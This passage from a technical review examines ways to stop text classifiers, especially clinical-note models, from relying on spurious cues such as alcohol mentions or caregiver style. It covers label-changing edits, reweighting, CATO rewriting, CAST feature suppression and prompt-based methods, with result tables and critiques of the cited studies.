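Training on their automatic edits raised accuracy on the human-edited film reviews from 61.5% to 74.4%, but lowered it on the originals from 81.6% to 74.2%. Training on human edits did better on both, reaching 86.9% on the edited reviews and 81.8% on the originals. Much of the gap came from words that the search had missed. It found only 32, and human annotators judged 27 of them correct. When people supplied 282 words instead, training on the automatic edits reached 85.7% on the edited reviews. Cutting the enlarged training sets back to their original size changed accuracy by less than four points.

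Antonyms work for sentiment because "boring" has an opposite. "Metformin" doesn't, and neither does a chest X-ray report.

### Edits that reach only part of the evidence

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, show why missed evidence does more harm than it might seem. In their linear model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The evidence xᵣ and the cue xₛ are lists of numbers that scatter around a mean, and the sign of the mean depends on the label:

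xᵣ | y ~ N(yμᵣ, σᵣ²I),  xₛ | y ~ N(yμₛ, σₛ²I).

N is the normal distribution, and I means that the noise in each number is independent. The evidence and the cue both correlate with the label in the training data, so a regression gives weight to both. A complete label-changing edit reverses y and shifts the evidence by −2yμᵣ, to where it would lie under the opposite label, but leaves the cue unchanged. In the combined original and edited data, the cue is unrelated to the label, so its weight falls to zero.

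If the evidence has two parts and editors change only the first, the second stays the same while the label reverses, just as the cue does. The weight on the second part therefore also falls to zero, and the model stops using some of the real evidence as well as the cue.

Whether incomplete edits are worse than no edits depends on how much of the evidence they change. Assume that all the noise variances are 1 and that the evidence and the cue are equally strong (‖μᵣ‖² = ‖μₛ‖² = 1), and let p be the share of ‖μᵣ‖² that belongs to the edited part. Error is the mean squared difference from an ideal model that uses all the evidence and ignores the cue, on test data where the cue is random. By Joshi and He's proposition, incomplete edits do worse than no edits when p is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.77. Their stated assumptions seem to give a lower threshold of one half, because the error works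 out at (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)) after incomplete edits and 1/6 without any. Under both thresholds, edits that change only a small part of the evidence leave the model worse off than no edits.

This could happen when a model classifies current drug use from clinical notes. A note can rule out current use with a negation ("denies heroin") or with a date ("heroin until 2010"). If editors always reverse the label by adding or removing "denies", the model can get every edited pair right without learning about dates.

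Joshi and He tested the idea on the 2019 SNLI edits, which they sorted by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs plus 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 unedited pairs. The columns give accuracy on four types of edit.

| Training data | One or a few words replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 69.3% |
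| With word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 66.0% |
| With insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 55.0% |
| With phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4 points but lowered accuracy on changed negations by 14. Training on phrase replacements, the broadest type of edit, did the least damage. But on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, adding word replacements improved accuracy on all five types of edit that Joshi and He tested.

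The edits also strengthened the existing association between negation words and contradiction. Inserting "not" is an easy way to make one sentence contradict another. Models trained on the edits correctly classified 55.7% of the MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, compared with 63.3% for models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Clinical notes are full of "denies" and "no evidence of", so careless editing could easily teach a model that any negation in a note means the patient is healthy.

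On MNLI as a whole, the edits made little difference to BERT's performance (60.2% against 59.7%) and reduced RoBERTa's (70.0% against 73.8%). RoBERTa may already have gained from its stronger pretraining what the edits could add. With SNLI, edits worked better than ordinary data only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples.

These results are consistent with the gains on Amazon and Yelp. Reviews of films, blenders and restaurants share many words of praise and complaint, so sentiment edits cover much of the evidence relevant to classifying other kinds of reviews. In natural language inference, by contrast, the answer can depend on a number, a verb or a "not". Clinical labels are probably closer to inference, since a diagnosis can depend on a negation, a date, a test result or whose illness the sentence describes.

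### More varied edits

One remedy is to vary the edits. When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples but included more types of edit, accuracy on MNLI rose. Later methods also drop the requirement that edits be as small as possible. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) generated looser rewrites of reviews that still resembled the originals. In some settings, training on these rewrites worked better than training on human edits, including on reviews from other domains.

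*CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to break a text into short subject-predicate-object statements. The model changes the statements that determine the label and keeps those that contain suspected cues. Software then shuffles some of the remaining statements and drops a few, and the model writes a new text from the result. On general text such as film reviews and inference pairs, CoBA beat other ways of adding data in most of the paper's tests.

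Jin and colleagues decide which words are evidence by training several classifiers and taking a majority vote on which words matter most. Words that are important in only a minority of the classifiers count as suspected spurious cues. This could fail badly in a hospital if all the classifiers are trained on the same notes, because they may all rely on mentions of alcohol, which would then count as evidence of drug use. Developers can add spurious cues to the list of suspected cues by hand, but only if they already know them.

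### Who can write the edits

The workers who edited film reviews spent about five minutes on each edit and earned $0.65 for it. Including the inference pairs and checking, the 2019 study paid workers $10,778 in total. A hospital couldn't hire the same people, because its editors would need medical training and access to patient records.

Longer texts are also harder to edit consistently. When two workers edited the same film review, the words they changed overlapped by 42% for reviews of up to 50 tokens and by 16% for those of more than 300. A discharge summary may record a patient's diabetes in the history, the medication list and the blood results. An editor who changes only the history produces a note that contradicts itself, and the new label may be wrong.

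Language models can write edits far more cheaply than people can. A typical prompt, from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), gives the model two sentences and a target label and asks for a minimal edit to the first sentence that makes the label true. *iFlip* (2026) refines such edits over several rounds of feedback and finds that changing more labels requires more editing.

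A model that can't do a task itself is unlikely to write good edits for it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, had GPT-3.5 write edits for smaller models that had only 5 to 50 training examples per label. GPT-3.5 was about 93% accurate at sentiment, and its edits raised the smaller models' accuracy by about 11 points. On a difficult dataset about the relations between people, places and organisations, GPT-3.5 scored only 22%, and its edits lowered the smaller models' scores by about 4 points. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but editing a medical case still requires knowing which finding decides the diagnosis.

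In *Beyond Accuracy* (September 2026), Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi tested this by giving six models 150 multiple-choice questions from MedQA. After a model answered, the researchers picked the first option it had not chosen as the target and asked for the smallest realistic change to the case that would make the target correct. The model then answered the rewritten question. The researchers counted the edit as valid if the model switched to the target and the change was plausible and limited.

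One valid edit changed the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the correct loading dose of heparin from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In an invalid edit, GPT-4o mini changed the sex of a patient with an inflamed bowel from male to female, but the answer stayed the same. Only 228 of the 900 edits (25.3%) were valid. The other 672 failed as follows.

| Type of failure | What went wrong | Share of invalid edits |
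|---|---|---|
| Same direction | The answer did not change | 57.3% |
| Too dramatic | The edit changed more of the case than necessary | 26.0% |
| Circular | The model restated the target answer instead of changing the clinical facts | 15.5% |
| Format failure | The software could not read the output | 1.2% |

Success rates ranged from 10.0% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to 63.3% for MedGemma-27B. Accuracy on the original questions was a poor predictor of success, since the DeepSeek model had answered 81.6% of them correctly.

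The test is hard in one respect, because the target was arbitrary and there may be no small change that leads to it. It is easy in another, because the same model wrote the edit and answered the new question, and an edit could count as valid even if that answer was medically wrong. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models, judged the plausibility of most of the edits, and no clinician checked them. None of the six is among the strongest models of late 2026, which may do much better.

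For training data, "same direction" failures are the most worrying. They made up 385 of the 900 attempts, and a developer who kept them would probably add hundreds of plausible cases with the wrong label. Checking the edits with a second model would catch some of these failures, but it might also discard the cases that are hardest for models, which are presumably the most useful.

### Studies on health text

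Few studies appear to have trained models on health text edited to change its label, and the clearest examples don't use hospital notes. Feder and colleagues trained on rewritten hospital notes, but their rewrites keep the diagnosis and change only the caregiver's style.

The task in *DFKI-NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Verma and Raithel, 2024) was to decide whether statements follow from reports of breast cancer trials or contradict them. Verma and Raithel changed numbers and meanings in the statements to produce 355 new examples with reversed labels, then trained the language model Mistral for an extra round on them. According to *SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024), the competition's organisers had edited statements in a similar way for the test but had not changed the training set.

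The extra training on edited texts made little difference. The model's score for changing its answer when an edit changed the label rose from 0.78 to 0.79, while its overall F1 score fell from 0.75 to 0.73. Verma and Raithel's main results don't include a model trained on 355 additional ordinary statements, so even the small gain may not be due to the edits.

*Data Augmentation for Mental Health Classification on Social Media* (2021) enlarged its training data by swapping words and translating posts into another language and back. These methods are meant to preserve the label, but they can change the evidence for it. In one example, software turned "a circulation problem" into "a relationship collapsed", which could strongly affect a classifier that detects distress.

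Supranes, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative comparison in *Concept-Aware Learning Framework for Detecting Common Symptoms in Social Media Text*. They used MedWeb, a set of short, tweet-like posts labelled for eight symptoms and illnesses. A post counts as positive only if the symptom occurred within the past 24 hours, so "Last month, I had a fever" is negative. They trained RoBERTa on 1,920 posts, then added 2,000 texts written by GPT-4.1 in one of four ways. Because every method added the same number of texts, the comparison separates the effect of editing from that of having more data.

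They tested each version on ordinary MedWeb posts, on pairs of posts that differ in one decisive detail, and on 200 posts from two other collections. Pair accuracy requires both answers in a pair to be right.

| Training data | MedWeb posts (F1) | Edited pairs (pair accuracy) | Outside posts (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts only | 0.871 | 0.342 | 0.797 |
| With back-translated posts | 0.881 | 0.363 | 0.796 |
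| With new posts modelled on a few examples | 0.886 | 0.565 | 0.811 |
| With new posts of specified timing, recovery and certainty | 0.883 | 0.776 | 0.834 |
| With label-changing edits | 0.865 | 0.829 | 0.806 |

The model trained on the original posts had mostly learned to spot symptom words. It got 5.9% of pairs right when the pairs differed in timing, and 7.7% when they differed in whether the person had recovered. Training on label-changing edits raised these figures to 91.8% and 78.6%.

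But new posts with specified timing, recovery and certainty brought most of the same improvement without any editing. Covering each kind of evidence in the training data seems to matter most, as Joshi and He's argument would predict. The pairs also favour the edits somewhat, because GPT-5 made the pairs by a process similar to the one used for the edits, though from different posts and with different prompts.

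On the outside posts, neither the edits nor the new posts alone produced a statistically significant gain. Both did when Supranes and colleagues also trained the model to predict timing, recovery and certainty as separate labels, and the scores were almost identical (0.856 with edits and 0.855 with new posts). However, the outside test is small and covers only flu and fever.

The quality of the edits also mattered. In a check of 30 edits from each model, 22 of GPT-4.1's were clearly acceptable, compared with 18 of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's. One of Qwen's edits advised people who "have to experience diarrhea" to wear a mask. When Qwen wrote the training texts, editing no longer had an advantage over writing new posts. RoBERTa's pair accuracy was 0.653 with edits and 0.728 with new posts.

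## Training on rewritten notes whose diagnosis stays the same

A label-preserving edit changes only the cue, so the editor doesn't have to write a convincing case with a different diagnosis. In the invented hospital, 160 of the 200 notes about drug users mention alcohol, as do 240 of the other 800. Suppose an editor copies every note, then deletes the line about drinking from each copy that has one and adds one to each copy that doesn't. The originals and copies together make 2,000 notes.

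| | Alcohol mentioned | Alcohol not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug users | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Others | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Rate of drug use | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The mention no longer helps a model predict drug use. The overall rate also stays at 20%, whereas label-changing edits raised it to 50%.

### Reweighting the original notes

Reweighting breaks the same association without any editing. During training, each note's error counts in proportion to a weight,

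w(y, c) = P(y) · P(c) / P(y, c),

where y is the label and c is the cue. The numerator is the share of notes that would have this combination if the label and the cue were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share. Drug users whose notes mention alcohol would make up 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of the notes if the two were unrelated. They actually make up 16%, so each gets a weight of 0.5.

| Group | Notes | Weight | Weighted count |
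|---|---|---|---|
| Drug users, alcohol mentioned | 160 | 0.5 | 80 |
| Drug users, alcohol not mentioned | 40 | 3.0 | 120 |
| Others, alcohol mentioned | 240 | 1.33 | 320 |
| Others, alcohol not mentioned | 560 | 0.86 | 480 |

The weighted rate of drug use is again 20% in both columns (80 of 400 and 120 of 600). But 40 notes now count as 120, so a few patients have a large influence on the model. If ten of the 40 came from one clinic with its own template, the model could easily learn to treat the template as a sign of drug use.

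Dividing the number of notes by the mean squared weight gives a rough effective sample size, here 1,000/1.24, or about 808 notes. A stronger correlation makes it much smaller. Suppose alcohol comes up in 196 of the 200 drug users' notes and 204 of the other 800. The four drug users' notes that don't mention alcohol then get a weight of 30 each, and the effective sample size falls to about 221. Toggling the mention would instead give the model 200 notes about drug users with no mention of alcohol, but 196 of them would be edited, so this is better only if the edits are good.

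### Recasting a note in another clinician's style

A line about beer is easy to delete, but a clinician's writing style runs through the whole note. Feder and colleagues treat the caregiver who wrote the note as the cue and try to estimate what every other caregiver would have written about the same patient. They call their method CATO, and train a classifier h to minimise the augmented risk

R(h) = (1/NK) Σᵢ Σ_c ℓ(h(x̂ᵢ(c)), yᵢ).

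N is the number of notes, K is the number of caregivers, and x̂ᵢ(c) is the estimate of note i as caregiver c would have written it. The label yᵢ is the same for all K versions, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. If caregiver c wrote note i, the method keeps the original. With perfect rewrites and unlimited notes, minimising this average would be the same as training on notes from a hospital that assigned patients to caregivers at random.

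Feder and colleagues compare this with reweighting through two bounds on the error in such a hospital. Both start from the error on the training data and add a penalty for having only N notes. With δ as the accepted chance that the bound fails, the main parts are

reweighting: √(2d · log(1/δ)/N),  augmentation: √(log(1/δ)/N) + D.

Here d measures how strongly the label and the cue depend on each other, and D measures how far the rewritten notes are from what the caregivers would really have written. (The paper prints d with its fraction upside down, and in that form d could never exceed 2 for a two-valued label and cue. The general result the paper cites uses the mean squared weight, which is 1.24 and 4.52 in the two examples above.) A stronger correlation therefore raises the penalty for reweighting but not for augmentation. D doesn't shrink as N grows, however, so with enough notes reweighting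 should do better than augmentation with imperfect rewrites.

One version of CATO prompts a language model to rewrite the original note in the style of caregiver c. The prompt includes the original note and notes that c wrote about patients with the same label and similar auxiliary data M, such as medications, lab results and vital signs.

The matching helps separate a caregiver's writing style from the kind of patients they treat, since the two are easy to confuse. Suppose one caregiver mostly treats people with high blood pressure and always writes down the reading. A model given only this caregiver's notes may treat high readings as part of the style and insert false ones into other patients' notes. If the model also has each patient's recorded blood pressure, it can insert the correct reading.

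This works only under an assumption that statisticians call no unmeasured confounding:

X(c) ⊥ C | M.

The method assumes that, among patients with the same auxiliary data, who wrote the note (C) is unrelated to what caregiver c would have written, X(c). This would fail if a senior doctor took the patients who looked most unwell in ways that no lab test picked up. Her notes would be gloomier because her patients were sicker, but the rewriting model would reproduce that tone as if it were her writing style. Each caregiver must also have treated patients of each kind, so that there are notes to imitate. Hospitals that send certain conditions to certain specialists will often break this second requirement, and the cue is strongest in those hospitals.

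The other version of CATO works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent a note, instead of writing new text. It borrows difference-in-differences, a method from economics that compares changes over time instead of levels. Feder and colleagues looked for patients whose last progress note and discharge summary came from the same caregiver. They matched each one to a similar patient whose progress note came from that caregiver but whose discharge summary came from a different one, c. The change between the matched patient's two notes estimates the effect of switching to caregiver c.

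In an invented example, an embedding has only two numbers, which rise with the length of the note and the severity of the illness, respectively. Patient A's progress note is (2, 5). Patient B's progress note, by the same doctor, is (3, 5), and B's discharge summary, by Dr Lee, is (7, 4). The change between B's two notes is (+4, −1). Adding it to A's progress note gives an estimate of the discharge summary Dr Lee would have written for A, (2, 5) + (4, −1) = (6, 4). Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and none has such a clear meaning.

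The calculation depends on what Feder and colleagues call the constant effect assumption,

xᵢ(c) = xᵢ,pre + ρ(c, mᵢ),

where xᵢ,pre is the embedding of the earlier note. The change ρ may depend on the new caregiver and the auxiliary data mᵢ, but on nothing else about the patient. If B fell out of bed between the two notes, the fall is part of the measured change, and the method adds it to A's embedding. Averaging over several matched patients would reduce this kind of error. Since matched patients share the label, the method should at least not import a different diagnosis.

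### Results at other hospitals

Feder and colleagues trained on MIMIC-III, which has notes by more than 3,500 healthcare professionals, and tested on notes from elsewhere. They started with PubMedBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical abstracts. In the main experiment, the model had to find medical conditions in patient reports. The outside test used notes from a 2010 i2b2 competition, and the MIMIC-III labels followed the competition's annotation rules.

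On the outside notes, the embedding version of CATO raised precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8, averaged over five runs. Reweighting and three other methods designed for shifts in the data helped less. Naive augmentation, which simply asks a language model for more examples, helped least. On held-out notes from MIMIC-III, only naive augmentation helped, and only slightly. This matches the graph in the first section, since a model gains nothing by ignoring style inside the hospital that supplied its training data.

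The pattern was similar when the model had to divide notes into sections without using the headings. The gain was smaller when it had to find remaining private details, such as demographic traits, in notes with the obvious identifiers already removed.

| Training method | F1 on MIMIC-III | F1 on outside notes | Precision on outside notes | Recall on outside notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original notes only | 79.3 | 66.9 | 53.3 | 90.1 |
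| Naive augmentation | 80.4 | 66.5 | 52.9 | 89.6 |
| Reweighting | 79.9 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 91.4 |
| CATO | 79.7 | 71.9 | 59.8 | 90.2 |

CATO outperforms reweighting by 1.9 points, but most of the drop in accuracy from MIMIC-III to the outside notes remains. The two collections presumably differ in more than caregivers' style. None of these experiments directly measures reliance on style, for instance by changing the style of a test note and counting how often the prediction changes, so the improvement in accuracy is indirect evidence that style lost its influence.

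### Restaurant reviews and deliberately bad edits

Feder and colleagues had more control in a test on restaurant reviews, where they could choose the cue and set its strength. The label was whether the overall rating was at least 3 out of 5, and the cue was whether the review mentioned the food. They selected reviews so that the label and the cue had a correlation of 0.72 in the training set but not in the test set. GPT-4 then rewrote each review as if the reviewer had been more concise or less concise, guided by matched reviews with the same ratings. The classifier was a logistic regression on word counts.

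| Training data | Accuracy without an added correlation | Accuracy when the correlation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Naive augmentation | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Reweighting | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Rewriting in the style of a matched review | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| CATO (matched review must differ in the cue) | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The bottom two rows differ in whether the matched review had to have the opposite value of the cue. That requirement seems to have added five points, but part of the difference may come from quantity, since CATO produced 2,537 extra reviews and ordinary matching only 926. Extra text alone is clearly not enough, because naive augmentation added 1,000 reviews and reduced accuracy.

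The researchers used simulated data so they could damage the edits on purpose. Each simulated example had 10 numbers that served as evidence and 300 that depended on an eight-valued cue. A perfect edit moved the 300 numbers from one cue value to another, and a damaged edit moved them only a fraction λ of the way, on average. With 600 training examples and a strong correlation, augmentation still beat the alternatives when λ was 0.2. Consistent with the bounds, accuracy with damaged edits levelled off as the training set grew, while reweighting kept improving and eventually overtook edits with λ = 0.2.

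The damage in these simulations is mild, because an edit that moves the cue only a fifth of the way changes too little but leaves the evidence intact. But a language model that rewrites a discharge summary can remove some of the evidence. Feder and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 rewrites an invented summary of a 58-year-old man with pneumonia. The rewrite keeps the diagnosis and the drugs, but drops his history of hypertension, his shortness of breath and the X-ray findings. It is still a fair training example for "pneumonia", but would be mislabelled as one for "hypertension".

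Part of the trouble here comes from *conciseness*, because a terse doctor would leave out some findings. No edit can reproduce that style and also keep every finding, so style and evidence are harder to separate in real notes than in the graph.

### When the editor guesses the context

Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) raise a different objection in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*. Before changing a text, a human or machine editor has to decide how it came about. If the editor always picks the most likely explanation, the classifier may still depend on the cue, even when every edit is well written.

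Their example is a classifier that predicts whether a product review is helpful. The cue is whether the reviewer liked the product. Ninety percent of the reviewers are straightforward, and the rest are sarcastic. Straightforward reviewers write positively about products they like and negatively about products they dislike. Sarcastic reviewers write positively about products they dislike and neutrally about products they like.

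A review with a positive tone may therefore come from a straightforward reviewer or a sarcastic one. Reversing the reviewer's opinion gives a negative review in the first case and a neutral one in the second. A classifier that ignores the cue must give all three versions the same answer. But the editor assumes that a positive tone comes from a straightforward reviewer and writes only the negative version, so the training data doesn't prevent the classifier from giving neutral reviews a different answer.

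Mouli and colleagues prove the general point with a small numerical model:

X = Z + 2U.

Z is the cue, equally likely to be −1 or 1. U is background noise that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The classifier sees only X, which can be −3, −1, 1 or 3. When X is 1, either Z = 1 and U = 0, or Z = −1 and U = 1, and the second explanation is twice as likely. An editor who considers both explanations links X = 1 to 3 and to −1. Doing the same for the other values links all four, so the classifier must give them the same answer. An editor who considers only the likelier explanation links 1 to 3 and −1 to −3 but doesn't link the two pairs, so the classifier can still give positive and negative values different answers. Z = 1 in 60% of cases where X is positive and only 40% where it is negative, so those answers can still carry some information about the cue.

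The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often, and Mouli and colleagues trained no classifiers on real text. Still, the problem is easy to imagine in a hospital. Suppose a note reads "Drinks heavily. Past issues with dependence." An editor removing mentions of alcohol will probably assume that the dependence was on alcohol and delete both sentences. But the second sentence could refer to opioids, in which case it should stay. If the editor always deletes it, the training data will lack the examples the model most needs, those with the vague phrase but no mention of drinking.

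Their remedy is to edit each text under all the likely explanations, or a random sample of them, instead of only the most likely one. For model-written notes, this would mean rewriting each note several times, with a different background stated in each prompt. CATO's auxiliary data should reduce the guessing because the record shows who wrote the note and what the patient was taking, but it can't show what a vague sentence meant.

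Language models also make changes that nobody asked for. *RATE* (2024), a study of models that score chatbot answers, rewrites a text to change the cue, rewrites it again to change the cue back, and compares the result with the original. A question about whether clothes should be "always the same size" came back as "annoyingly the same size", because the model had to add a sentiment to a neutral question. Some models answered questions instead of rewriting them. A hospital could use the same check by rewriting Dr A's notes in Dr B's style and then back in Dr A's. Any clinical finding lost in the process would be a reason to discard the rewrite.

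### Keeping the medical terms

In *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration*, Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent such losses with a second model. A small model that recognises 107 types of biomedical terms first lists the terms it finds in a note. They then prompt a general language model to rewrite the note but keep every listed term.

The small model misses some terms, but its help should still reduce the damage. Let r be the share of critical terms that it finds, p the chance that an unprotected term gets changed, and ε the chance that the language model changes a term despite the instruction. The expected share of changed terms is at most

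rε + (1 − r)p.

With invented values of r = 0.8, p = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, this gives 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18, or 18%, down from 50% without the list.

Cho and colleagues measured real losses on 300 notes. They counted exact terms, and also counted concepts so that "heart attack" would match "myocardial infarction".

| Rewriting method | Terms kept | New terms per 100 in the original | Concepts kept | New concepts per 100 in the original |
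|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rewriting | 51% | 59 | 56% | 29 |
| Changing only the style | 47% | 62 | 72% | 38 |
| Keeping listed terms | 79% | 33 | 73% | 26 |

Including the list preserved far more exact terms but raised the share of concepts kept only from 72% to 73%, so much of what it prevented was apparently harmless rewording. It did reduce invented concepts, from 38 to 26 per 100. Three nurses also marked the critical information in 26 discharge summaries. Rewriting with the list kept 79% of the critical concepts they marked, compared with 69% for style-only rewriting.

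Cho and colleagues label the style-only method "CATO", but it is a simplified version that asks a language model to change the writing style. The embedding method behind Feder and colleagues' main clinical results generates no text, so it cannot drop terms in rewriting. The rewriting models were also small, with 3 billion parameters or fewer for the guided method. The models of late 2026 would probably drop far fewer terms.

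Training on the guided rewrites gave the best average results on three tasks. BERT's accuracy at predicting readmission within 30 days was 72.1% with the original notes, 73.0% with style-only rewrites and 75.7% with guided ones. For predicting deaths in hospital, the figures were 89.7%, 92.3% and 92.9%. But both training and test notes came from MIMIC-III, so these gains aren't evidence that the models stopped using that hospital's cues. The guided rewrites may help simply because they add training data.

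The rewrites are label-preserving edits, which change a note's wording but not its label. They are counterfactual only in a loose sense, because nobody chooses a cue and sets it to a new value. If the small model treats "alcohol" as a medical term, the list will keep the mention in every rewrite, and its correlation with drug use will be as strong as before.

### New examples for rare classes

Some similar-sounding work generates new texts instead of editing existing ones. In *VISHC at PsyDefDetect*, Vu, Pham and Pham (2026) classified psychological defences (unconscious ways of handling distress) in turns from emotional-support conversations. The nine labels include "no defence" and "needs more information". Because some labels are rare, the researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write new examples for them. Each prompt contained a source of stress from a real conversation, such as losing a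 job, and a clinical definition of the defence to be expressed.

These examples are not counterfactual texts because they have no originals to compare them with. Having the model write about the same job loss once with each defence would be a small change to the design and could make them counterfactual. The topic would then no longer predict the label, and the texts would form a set of label-changing edits.

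The benefit was modest. The researchers report macro-F1, which averages F1 over all classes, so rare and common classes count equally.

| Size of the rare classes | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original size | 55.1% | 25.4% |
| 2 times | 55.1% | 28.0% |
| 5 times | 54.9% | 27.8% |
| 8 times | 58.3% | 24.6% |
| 10 times | 52.5% | 22.4% |

Vu and colleagues emphasise the improvement over a prompted Llama model, which had a macro-F1 of 8.6%. But their system also used a different classifier and 150 clinical indicators as extra input. The first row adds no synthetic text, according to the paper's definition of its scales, so the new examples seem to account for at most 2.6 points of the improvement. Doubling the rare classes improved results, but increasing them tenfold made results worse.

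Accuracy is misleading here because 243 of the 472 test examples belonged to one class, mature coping, so always choosing that class would be right 51% of the time. The version submitted to the competition, trained with rare classes expanded to eight times their original size, labelled 77% of the "neurotic" examples as mature coping. A second model checked the labels of the synthetic texts, but no clinician did, and Vu and colleagues acknowledge that both models could give a text the same label even if it doesn't show that defence.

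### Suppressing artifacts without rewriting

If a cue is a matter of formatting, a developer may not need new notes. Deleting or masking the cue is simplest. Another team, the Cho and colleagues who predicted discharge after spinal surgery, masked words such as "discharge" before the final training. They caution that the model may still infer the masked words from context, so masking weakens the cue without removing it. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, replace event names with random letters, but they tested this on reasoning problems, not clinical text.

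CAST, the method in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, removes artifacts from the model's internal representation instead. It first trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each token's representation into a few active features out of several thousand. In each of three runs, a language model reads the ten passages that activate each feature most strongly and describes what they have in common. CAST suppresses a feature only if the language model labels it in all three runs as an artifact of formatting or de-identification that is unrelated to mortality. Typical examples are line breaks, list markers and the placeholders that replace patients' names.

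For token t with representation hₜ, the method then computes

h̃ₜ = hₜ − Σⱼ zₜⱼ wⱼ,

where the sum runs over the suppressed features, zₜⱼ is the strength of feature j and wⱼ is its direction in the representation. Everything else passes through unchanged. The later layers of the model train on h̃ₜ, so they can't learn to use the suppressed features.

Mu and Chen, who developed CAST, tested it on predicting death within 30 days of leaving hospital, using 49,832 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV. About 3.7% of the cases were positive. The main results compare CAST with ordinary fine-tuning in eight settings, combining two base models, two layers and two kinds of autoencoder. At the usual 50% threshold, F1 rose in all eight settings, and the increase was significant in five.

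That result looks weaker once each model has a suitable threshold. When Mu and Chen chose the threshold on separate validation data, F1 rose in six of the eight settings and fell in two, but none of the rises was significant. AUPRC didn't improve significantly in any setting, but the predicted probabilities became significantly more accurate in seven of the eight. CAST seems mainly to have corrected overestimated risks, with less effect on which patients the model ranked as most likely to die.

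Deleting the visible artifacts from the text before training, a less demanding alternative, raised F1 at the 50% threshold for one base model and lowered it for the other. In a further check, suppressing artifact features improved performance while suppressing the same number of mortality-related features reduced it, so the effect depended on which features were suppressed.

Mu and Chen also tested the trained models on MIMIC-III, where the best version of CAST again had a higher F1 than fine-tuning in every setting. But MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same Boston hospital, and Mu and Chen don't treat this as a test on a new institution.

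CAST isn't a counterfactual method because it doesn't create alternative versions of notes. It also doesn't suppress cues that have medical content, such as a mention of alcohol. Among the clinical features that Mu and Chen list for one of their base models, a "soft" abdomen, often with normal bowel sounds, raised the predicted risk of death most. This is a normal examination finding, but CAST wouldn't suppress it because it is clinical.

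## Step-by-step reasoning and warnings in the prompt

A hospital can change a model's prompt even if it can't access the model's weights. In their 2025 study of drug status, Sakib and colleagues tested the five-step chain-of-thought prompt and the warning prompt. The first makes the model write out the relevant passages, in the hope that it will detect when none of them mentions drugs. The warning is more direct because it tells the model not to infer one behaviour from another.

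### False positives for drug use

The researchers used the MIMIC-III notes in SHAC. They counted a model's answer of "current" or "past" drug use as a false positive if the annotators had found no drug use or no information about it. They compared notes that document drinking with notes that don't. The second group includes notes that say "denies alcohol", so the notes are grouped by documented drinking rather than by whether they mention alcohol. The published percentages are consistent with 145 notes in the first group and 222 in the second.

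The table gives the false-positive rates for alcohol and the gaps, in percentage points, for both alcohol and smoking.

| Model and method | Notes with alcohol use | Notes without | Alcohol gap | Smoking gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, no examples | 66.2% | 28.8% | 37.4 | 31.4 |
| Llama-70B, three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 36.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama-70B, up to eight examples | 45.5% | 10.8% | 34.7 | 10.2 |
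| Llama-70B, warning | 40.7% | 5.4% | 35.3 | 18.4 |
| Llama-70B, chain-of-thought | 33.8% | 6.8% | 27.0 | 15.2 |
| Llama-8B, no fine-tuning | 73.1% | 37.4% | 35.7 | 40.4 |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuned | 32.4% | 12.2% | 20.3 | 29.1 |

Sakib and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought helps models avoid superficial cues. False positives among drinkers fell from 66.2% to 33.8% with the chain-of-thought prompt, but more than half of that improvement came from the three examples it included. According to the paper's appendix, the chain-of-thought prompt builds on the prompt with three examples, so the fair comparison is with that prompt's rate of 48.3%. The appendix doesn't make clear whether the warning prompt also had examples.

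The results cast doubt on whether the prompts stopped the model from treating alcohol as a sign of drug use. If they had, errors should have fallen mainly among drinkers, but they also fell among everyone else, from 28.8% to 11.7% with examples, 5.4% with the warning and 6.8% with chain-of-thought. As a result, only chain-of-thought noticeably reduced the gap between the two groups. Even that reduction could be partly chance, because with this many notes each gap has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 10 points. For smoking, the examples produced most of the improvement, and eight examples did better than chain-of-thought.

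Even a real fall in the gap wouldn't prove that the model relied less on alcohol. Suppose a prompt simply makes the model more reluctant to report drug use in any note. Both rates then fall, and the gap shrinks as they approach zero. A measure that general reluctance affects less is the odds ratio,

odds ratio = [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)],

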